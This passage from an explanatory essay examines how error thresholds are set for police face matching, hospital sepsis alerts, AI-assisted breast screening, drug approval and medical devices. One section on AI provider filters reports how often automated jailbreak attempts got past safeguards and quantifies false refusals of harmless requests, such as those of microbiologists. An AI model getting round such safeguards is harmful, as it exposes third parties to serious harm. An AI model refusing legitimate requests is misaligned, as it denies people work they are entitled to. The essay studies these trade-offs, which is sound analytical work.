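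It is also unclear what refusing catastrophic risk would mean in practice. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. A limit of zero would therefore rule out everything, and in the remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Altman doesn't say what higher limit he would accept.

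## Error rates chosen by police forces, hospitals and AI providers

The people exposed to a deployed system seldom have a say in its error rate. The vendor supplies software that scores each case, usually with a recommended cut-off, and the buyer keeps that default or changes it. London's police use the default threshold of 0.6 in NEC's software for their street cameras, according to the trade publication ID Tech Wire. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which is the rate that matters to a passer-by. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were false, which was about 0.5%.

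Buyers rarely state how they weigh the two errors, but their choices and complaints reveal something about it.

### The police face database

British police also search for faces in still pictures. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and Cognitec software compares it with about 19 million photographs police took of people in custody. The software lists the faces that score above the operating threshold. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any apparent match to an investigator. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

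A false positive in such a search picks out someone in the database who resembles the suspect but may have been nowhere near the crime. The test, reported in full in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), measured how often this happens. The laboratory used pictures of 401 recruited people and a database of about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

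| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

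Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people outside it. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 true matches and prevent 25 false ones. On these figures, the force should raise the threshold to 0.85 unless it considers a missed suspect more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false match. Raising it again to 0.90 would lose another 55 true matches and prevent the last two false ones, which makes sense only if a false match is more than 27 times as bad as a miss.

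At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person was over 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a White person. At 0.70, it was only about four times as likely, but half of all searches for Black people who weren't in the database produced a false match. A stricter threshold can therefore widen the ratio between groups while reducing false matches in every group, so the ratio is a poor guide to which setting does less harm.

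The laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the list if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the people falsely matched but about 1% of the arrests in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27% of the people falsely matched and 7% of the arrests.

### A higher threshold that lasted a month

The Home Office, which commissioned the test, received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. They drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

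Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The change also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was reversed the following month. One document describes the complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

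Other accounts of the reversal trace back to this investigation. Official publications confirm the bias and several of the dates, but the Home Office's summary doesn't mention a change of threshold, and neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which setting was in use. According to the summary, the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, it reached that level only at thresholds of around 0.80 or below. Police were therefore probably using a setting at which searches for Black and Asian people produce far more false matches than searches for White people. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances to match the wrong face.

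The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many offenders the police would have missed, because a "possible match" may be the right person or the wrong one. In the test, even the strictest threshold kept 92% of true matches, which suggests most of the lost leads were wrong. But the test pictures were mostly clear, and a blurred security camera image gives a lower score even when the match is right, so the real loss of true matches was probably larger.

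Scottish figures support the view that most leads are unproductive. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match in 81 of 4,006 searches, or about 2%, including searches of a separate database of child abuse images. If English forces have a similar success rate, the great majority of searches that return a possible match do not identify anyone. Forces that judged the higher threshold by the number of leads would have counted losing a wrong match as a drawback.

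The main defence of a low threshold is that people check the results. The Home Office points out that a trained user and an investigator must both review every possible match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

A police inspection in 2026 weakened that defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's findings, which came out in November. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they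 should have deleted, which exposes people who should not have been in the database to false matches. Poor records make the harm hard to measure. If nobody logs why a person became a suspect, a lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none.

The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-matching software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% figure may not cover exactly the same searches as the earlier 56%, but it gives no sign that police had returned to the stricter threshold.

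Newer software may help. Cognitec said it had improved accuracy and reduced bias in several releases since version 5.5, which the police use, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which testers found to have no significant bias at suitable settings, and in December 2025 planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published in November 2026, says forces can start using the new algorithm from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem.

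The Home Office also announced plans for a law that would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Oversight had depended on what the police and the Home Office chose to disclose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about a year after ministers did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

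### Hospital alerts and cancer screening

Hospitals choose thresholds for patients who may be harmed by either error. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can kill quickly, so hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that scores each patient's risk. Epic, the medical records company that supplies the model, recommended setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a cut-off of 6.

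Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, or 18% of all stays, so about seven out of eight alerts were false. Doctors had often spotted the true cases already. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

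The model missed 1,709 patients, though staff could still notice that they were ill. The false alarms took up nurses' and doctors' time and could lead to unnecessary tests or drugs. The threshold formula uses a fixed value for the harm from each false alarm, but in a hospital that harm grows with the number of alarms, because staff who see too many false ones start to ignore the true ones.

Epic had reported considerably better figures for the model. The company replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, according to the news site STAT. This makes sense because patients differ between hospitals, but a small hospital may not have the staff to do the statistical work.

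MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, published its cut-offs in its registration. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored the mammograms for cancer risk, and two radiologists read roughly the riskiest tenth while one read the rest. For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists had to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, reported results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI software or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with the software, compared with 262 among 52,872 with double reading. They called back almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer, 772 with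 the software and 765 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do with the software.

Radiologists using this design might have missed cancers in the low-scoring women, whose scans no longer went to a second reader. The researchers checked for this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In a follow-up paper in the *Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The saving in labour therefore doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers. However, some of the extra cancers found with the software may be overdiagnosed, and a count of false positives doesn't include the harm of treating those.

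### Filters on AI models

An AI provider builds its own filters and sets their thresholds. Anthropic uses additional AI models, which it calls constitutional classifiers, to read requests and replies and block those that seem likely to help someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Providers also filter requests for help with hacking.

Filters like these make mistakes because legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. A vaccine researcher may ask about the same virus as a terrorist, and a security engineer looks for the same weaknesses as a criminal. When a filter blocks the researcher or the engineer, that person loses time and the provider may lose a customer. When it lets a dangerous request through, the harm falls mostly on third parties.

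*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an early version of Anthropic's filter that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the computation needed. In a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reported a false refusal rate of 0.05% and about 1% extra computation.

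Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, ten of which are dangerous, and its filter stops nine of those. At a false refusal rate of 0.38%, the filter would also refuse about 38,000 harmless requests a day, and at 0.05% about 5,000. Even at the lower rate, only about 1 refusal in 550 would be correct, so the provider would be acting as if a miss were at least several hundred times as bad as a false refusal. That is easy to defend if a miss could help start an epidemic, but harder if the filter is meant to stop minor vandalism of websites.

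The average also hides who gets refused. Suppose that microbiologists send 1 in 1,000 of those requests and receive half of the 5,000 false refusals. The filter would then wrongly refuse a quarter of their requests, while almost nobody else would notice it. A provider that watches only the overall rate could conclude that the filter barely affects its customers.

Much of the saving in computation came from checking in two stages. A test that needs little computation screens every exchange using the main model's internal signals and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The test's threshold can be low because a false positive at that stage leads only to another check. Similarly, a high score from the software in the Swedish trial led to a reading by a second radiologist rather than a diagnosis.

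Anthropic reduced the harm of false positives in another way when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A researcher whose harmless question triggers the safeguards still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Because this does less harm than a refusal would, the provider can act on weaker suspicions. The gain in safety depends on whether the weaker model is unable to give much dangerous help and whether the filter covers the traffic that contains dangerous requests.

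### Which errors the chooser pays for

The police accept few false alerts from street cameras but many false matches from the database, perhaps because of how each error affects them. A false alert in the street takes up officers' time and can lead to a lawsuit, as in Thompson's case. An operator can dismiss a wrong face on a list in a few seconds, and the person it belongs to usually never finds out, whereas investigators notice when a search returns no matches.

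There is also a good reason to use a looser threshold for the database: a wrong listing does less harm on average than a wrong stop, provided that the people who review the list are careful. The force's incentives and a fair weighing of the harms therefore both support a looser threshold, so the choice alone can't show which of them led to it. The forces' complaints are better evidence, because they were about lost leads and came after the forces had learned that the lower threshold produced more biased results.

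Hospital staff hear every false alarm, but a patient whose sepsis the software missed looks much like any other patient who got worse. That puts pressure on a hospital to raise its cut-off or turn off the alerts, even if patients would accept more alarms. The Swedish researchers could better judge their choice because they counted the cancers that screening missed. AI providers can count refusals every day, and annoyed customers can leave, but investigators may never trace an attack to a particular model.

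Some choices don't fit this pattern. Anthropic tested a filter that added 23.7% to its computing costs in order to prevent harm that would fall mostly on outsiders. It may have feared for its reputation, expected regulation or wanted to prevent the harm. The police chiefs' council raised its threshold in 2024 before any court or regulator required it to, although the change didn't last. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause came before the regulator audited the force, though an approaching audit may have given the force more reason to worry about those errors.

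## How drug regulators balance harmful approvals against delayed cures

A drug regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can reject or delay one that works. The regulator neither sells nor takes the drug, but it too suffers more from one error than the other, because patients who took a harmful drug can name it and complain, while people who died waiting for a good one rarely knew it existed.

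The FDA limits wrongful approvals with a statistical test. In a typical trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the results. A useless drug will sometimes look better by luck. At the usual one-sided significance level of 2.5%, a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would produce results at least as good no more than 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call it a false positive, or Type I error, when a useless drug passes the test, and a false negative, or Type II error, when a drug that works fails it. Trials commonly allow a 10% or 20% chance of a false negative, several times the limit on false positives.

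### Thalidomide and the cost of delay

In the late 1950s, companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it without more evidence of its safety. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The FDA already had the power to block unsafe drugs, so the new requirement did not address the safety failure that had prompted it.

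Officials face much less scrutiny for delaying good drugs than for approving harmful ones. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of delay in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to that year's drug law. He found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market, since sales of new drugs had held up about as well before 1962 as after. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

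Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law for most of that time. Peltzman also used sales to judge whether drugs worked, although doctors often can't tell from their own patients. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 older products, it judged about 30% ineffective. Peltzman's figure is therefore probably too high, but the comparison with Britain suggests that the law delayed or prevented some useful drugs.

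### A different significance level for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate which significance level would do patients the least harm. They point out that medicine's usual error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does not cause deaths from untreated disease.

They measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For a wrongful approval, they use the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment in the United States, 0.07 per patient. For a wrongful rejection, they use the severity of the disease that the drug would have treated:

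severity = (D + YLD) / (D + N)

Here D is the number of deaths from the disease in a year and N is the number of people living with it. YLD, or years lived with disability, weights each year of illness by how disabling it is, from 0.005 for mild anaemia to 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, while prostate cancer, which has good treatments, has a severity of 0.05.

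Trials also do harm, because participants suffer the side effects of useless drugs and each extra participant slightly delays a working drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all tested drugs work, and that a working drug improves patients' results by one-eighth of a standard deviation. They then choose the trial size and passing score that minimise total expected harm.

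The score, Z, is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A useless drug scores zero on average, and a working drug scores *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. The best passing score is

λ = *d*/2 − ln(c<sub>2</sub>/c<sub>1</sub>) / *d*

where c<sub>1</sub> is the harm per patient from a wrongful approval and c<sub>2</sub> the harm from a wrongful rejection. If the two are equal, the passing score is halfway between zero and *d*. For pancreatic cancer, a wrongful rejection is about ten times as bad. With 1,027 patients in each group, *d* is about 2.8 and the passing score drops to 0.59, which a useless drug would exceed 28% of the time.

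This is another form of the cost rule for operating thresholds. The FDA should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if the chance that it works, given the trial results, is at least 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer, the required chance is about 58%.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
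| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS (in 2010) | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give optimal significance levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A single level of 2.5% is thus too strict for the deadliest diseases and too loose for milder ones. The formula also implies that a trial with a 2.5% level and a 10% chance of missing a working drug is best only if a wrongful approval is about three times as bad as a wrongful rejection, which few people with pancreatic cancer would agree with.

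The percentages are less convincing than the pattern, because they depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best level would be 51.2%. If only 10% did, it would be about 4%, close to current practice. The model also counts the full severity of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure. If the drug removed only a fifth of that burden, the best level would be about 6%. And if more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have more reason to test poor ones.

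Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a panel of patient representatives could estimate how much harm each type of error causes, but FDA officials would still make the decision.

### AIDS patients demand faster approval

HIV/AIDS has a level close to the conventional one in the table because effective treatments existed by 2010. In the mid-1980s there were none, and most people died within a few years of diagnosis. Regulators approved the first drug, AZT, in 1987 after a trial in which 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug.

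Activists argued that dying people should be free to take drugs that might not work. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 demonstrators, organised largely by the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 175 of them. That month the FDA announced rules for quicker approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For example, a trial could show that an HIV drug raised the number of certain immune cells, without waiting to see whether it reduced deaths. The company then had to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the FDA's descriptions of its faster programmes to suggest that they used a looser significance level, which would let ineffective drugs pass by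 chance more often.

Early approval based on surrogate measures worked well for HIV. The FDA took only weeks to approve some of the drugs that made combination therapy possible, and US deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. But the Concorde trial, which followed 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms, showed that surrogates could be misleading. Starting AZT early improved participants' immune cell counts but did not help them live longer. By 1994 activists were divided over saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug. The Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a large trial before approving it, while others wanted it released quickly.

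The later record of accelerated approvals is mixed, particularly in cancer. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of these uses helped patients live longer or better, and companies had withdrawn 10. Withdrawal can be slow. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and in January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on when such a trial counts as under way.

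The protesters of 1988 wanted to take more risk than the regulator would allow, and that was probably the right choice for them. But later patients need to know whether a drug works, and doctors may never find out once it is on sale, because fewer people will join a trial in which they may get a placebo.

### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually required two successful trials, which reduced a useless drug's chance of passing from the 2.5% limit for a single trial to about 0.06%. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced that one trial with supporting evidence would be the new default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of whether they would work. Researchers can now often show how a drug acts in the body, and a further trial may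 cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, and each trial of an effective drug has a 90% chance of detecting that it works. The table shows how many drugs would win approval.

| Trials required | If half of the drugs work | If one in ten works |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,500 working, 125 useless | 900 working, 225 useless |
| Two | 4,050 working, 3 useless | 810 working, 6 useless |

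If half of the drugs work, the second trial blocks 122 useless drugs but also 450 good ones. Requiring that trial is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is at least 3.7 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, even before counting the delay. If one in ten works, one in five drugs approved after a single trial is useless. The second trial then blocks 219 useless drugs and 90 good ones, and is worthwhile even if a wrongful approval is only half as bad as a wrongful rejection. The case for one trial therefore depends on how good companies have become at choosing which drugs to test.

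The FDA partly accepts this in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance released in June. If there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, a single trial at the 2.5% level may not be enough, and the agency may demand a stricter level. It may also accept a looser one where flexibility is justified. A company relying on one trial generally needs either highly persuasive results or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Prasad and Makary would still sometimes require a second trial, for instance when a drug has no clear mechanism or affects only a surrogate outcome.

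The new default is a smaller change than it sounds. In 1997, Congress allowed approval based on one trial plus supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval was one, and worries that the evidence has become weaker. The new default was also controversial inside the agency. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that it led at least one senior official to leave.

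In January 2026 the FDA also published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability that the drug works, perhaps based on earlier trials, and updates it with the new results. This is most useful for rare diseases and for children, where researchers can't recruit enough patients for a large trial. It also estimates how likely the drug is to work, which is what patients care about.

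But the method doesn't determine how high that probability must be. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary by statisticians, points out with some disappointment that the first approach the FDA offers is to set the required probability so that useless drugs pass no more often than in a conventional trial. This approach keeps the old limit on wrongful approvals, whatever the disease. To get the thresholds that Isakov and colleagues recommend, the FDA would also have to state how bad each error is.

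### An FDA for AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress to consider an FDA-like agency for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define the core of such a system as approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would. A company that will need approval for its next product also has a reason to behave well with this one. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts the veto with fines, which large technology companies can treat as an ordinary expense.

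Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs. A drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability, but nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. Drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals and patients, whereas a developer can train and test a model on its own computers, and other companies may then adapt it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly, though better tests and experience with other AI rules could reduce the problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation but also recommends preparatory steps before a government applies it to frontier models.

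The FDA's way of weighing errors also depends on patients being exposed to both kinds of error and able to refuse treatment, like women deciding whether to have breast screening. Patients' own preferences are therefore a reasonable guide to the threshold. Someone who uses a chatbot for medical advice is in much the same position, but a bystander harmed by a terrorist with the help of a model she has never used is not, because she cannot refuse the risk.

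Staged testing carries over better to AI. Drug companies usually test a drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and an AI developer can similarly give a model to a small group of testers before releasing it widely. However, small groups rarely reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An AI developer can run millions of tests, but those tests may not resemble what a determined attacker would try. The FDA can also take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are on other people's computers.

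The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, although thalidomide injured children who had not chosen it. A bad answer from an AI may likewise mislead only the user, but a cyberattack or an epidemic that AI enables also harms people who never used the model. This difference affects how many errors a regulator can allow. Suppose that one in ten models submitted for approval would cause a catastrophe, and that a test wrongly passes 2.5% of those and correctly passes 90% of the safe ones. About 0.3% of approved models would then be catastrophic, three times society's break-even probability in the invented release example. Useless drugs approved at the same rate would do limited harm before doctors noticed.

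An approval system for AI could therefore borrow the FDA's methods for products whose users bear most of the risk, such as a medical chatbot, but would need a far stricter limit for models that could cause a catastrophe. It would also need to publish that limit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a White House order on frontier AI has created something like an FDA in practice, because companies have had to hold back models while officials evaluated them. Cato complains that nobody knows what made those models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. By contrast, a drug company normally agrees with the FDA on what counts as success before its trial begins.

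## How medical device regulators use patients' own trade-offs

Medical device companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, following a process set out in ISO 14971, an international standard that regulators in the United States, Europe and many other countries recognise. A company lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and compares the results with the criteria in its risk plan. It might accept a brief rash in 1 use in 100, for example, but an injury needing surgery in only 1 in 100,000. If a risk is too high, the company must first look for a safer design, then for a protective feature such as an alarm, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. If no practicable measure brings the risk within the criteria, the company can still go ahead by showing that the device's medical benefits outweigh the risk.

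The standard sets no numerical limits, because no single limit would suit both a pacemaker and a thermometer. Instead, the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in the answer, proposes how much risk is acceptable, and an outside reviewer checks its reasoning and can reject it. In the United States, the FDA reviews the riskier devices before sale. In the EU, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates and the manufacturer pays.

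The FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices* explains that US law requires the agency to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. EU law also requires benefits to outweigh risks, but adds a duty to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, a heart pump saves 50 lives and causes ten strokes, and a filter would prevent four of those strokes without any drawback for patients. Without the filter, the pump might still pass a simple weighing of benefit against risk, but EU law would require the filter. In practice the difference is smaller, because the FDA also considers safer alternatives and what the company has done to reduce risk. The EU's AI Act uses wording similar to the device rules.

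The EU rules also protect people other than the patient, such as a nurse working beside an X-ray machine. However, they weigh the nurse's risk against the patient's benefit, and they don't require anyone to ask the nurse whether that trade-off is fair.

### Asking patients to choose between devices

In 2012 the FDA said that patients differ in how much risk they will accept and that its reviewers should take this into account. It then sponsored a survey, run by the research institute RTI International, of 540 American adults with obesity about surgically implanted weight-loss devices.

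A draft of the questionnaire, the FDA's *Obesity Survey*, described the features of such devices one at a time: the type of operation, the diet patients must follow, how much weight they lose and for how long, the side effects, and the chance of dying within a year. It illustrated the chance of dying with a picture of 100 human figures, with the deaths coloured in. People then answered a question to test whether they could read the picture, and anyone who got it wrong received an explanation.

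Each person then made eight choices, each between two imaginary devices. In one sample question, device A takes off 15 pounds for five years, with a month of side effects and a 10% chance of death. Device B takes off 60 pounds for one year, with a year of side effects and a 1% chance of death. After each choice, people also said whether they would get the device they preferred if it were available, because someone can prefer B to A and still want neither.

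This method is called a discrete-choice experiment. Nobody has to state how many pounds a life is worth. Instead, researchers vary the features and work out from many choices how much weight people give to each one. In the usual model, a device's value V is the sum of the weights of its features, and the chance that someone picks A over B is

P(A) = e<sup>V<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>V<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>V<sub>B</sub></sup>).

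If the two devices are equally attractive, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. The researchers look for the weights that best match the choices people made.

Those weights yield two numbers, both defined in a report by the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership of companies, government bodies and non-profits (MDIC (2015)). The minimum required benefit is the smallest benefit that would make up for a given risk. The maximum acceptable risk is the greatest increase in harm that a patient would accept for a given benefit.

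Suppose that each percentage point of body weight a patient loses and keeps off for five years is worth 1 point. The operation and diet subtract 4 points, the side effects subtract 3, and each 1 in 1,000 chance of death subtracts another 3. A device with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death then has to take off at least 10% of the patient's weight. If it takes off 13%, the extra 3 points would offset another 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so the maximum acceptable risk is 2 in 1,000. This is a break-even probability like those in the earlier examples, except that the values come from the person who would bear the risk.

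According to *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions*, the researchers built a spreadsheet that does this calculation, with a margin of error, for any device with the features in the survey. RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision* reports that relatively risk-tolerant patients would accept a 0.01% risk of death if they could lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years, so other patients would want to lose more or keep it off longer.

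The sample questions in the draft used death risks of 1% and above, at least 100 times the 0.01% in that result. If the final survey did the same, the result depends on an assumption about how people's feelings about risk change between 0% and 1%. The draft also included an instruction to assume that insurance would pay all medical bills. That keeps answers focused on health but leaves out the cost to everyone else who pays for the insurance.

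### An implant that missed its goals

The FDA first used the survey when it reviewed the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce appetite. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence. In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 162 people to the implant and 77 to a sham operation with a device that delivered no pulses. Everyone received advice on diet and exercise. The researchers measured excess weight loss, which is how much of their weight above a body mass index of 25 people lost within a year, as a percentage.

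| Goal set before the trial | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra excess weight loss compared with the sham group | 10 percentage points | 8.5 points |
| Implant patients losing at least 20% of excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Implant patients losing at least 25% of excess weight | 45% | 38.3% |
| Serious harm from the implant, its placement or the therapy | under 15% | 3.7% |

The implant missed all three weight goals but met the safety goal. In an earlier trial of a previous version, patients lost an average of 12.1% of their excess weight with the real treatment and 12.0% with the sham.

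The FDA's outside advisers nevertheless voted that the benefits outweighed the risks, MassDevice reported. One adviser argued that the weight loss was large compared with that from other products he had reviewed, though it missed the trial's criteria. The FDA approved the implant in January 2015. Healio (2015) reports that the agency considered the trial, the advisers' recommendations and the survey, and required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

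RTI International announced at the time that this was the first approval that a patient-preference study had influenced. But its later account, *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, concedes that nobody can say how much weight the FDA gave the survey. The advisers' vote and the low rate of serious harm might have been enough for approval without it.

The survey's figures give the implant only modest support. Given the trial patients' average body mass index of about 41, those with the implant lost roughly 9% of their total body weight, close to the 10% that risk-tolerant patients wanted. But people in the sham group lost about 6%, so the implant accounted for only about 3 percentage points. The risk-tolerant patients also wanted the loss to last five years, but the FDA had only 18 months of data, and many participants had dropped out by then. Nobody died in the trials, but about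 550 operations were too few to rule out a death risk of 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% in the survey result.

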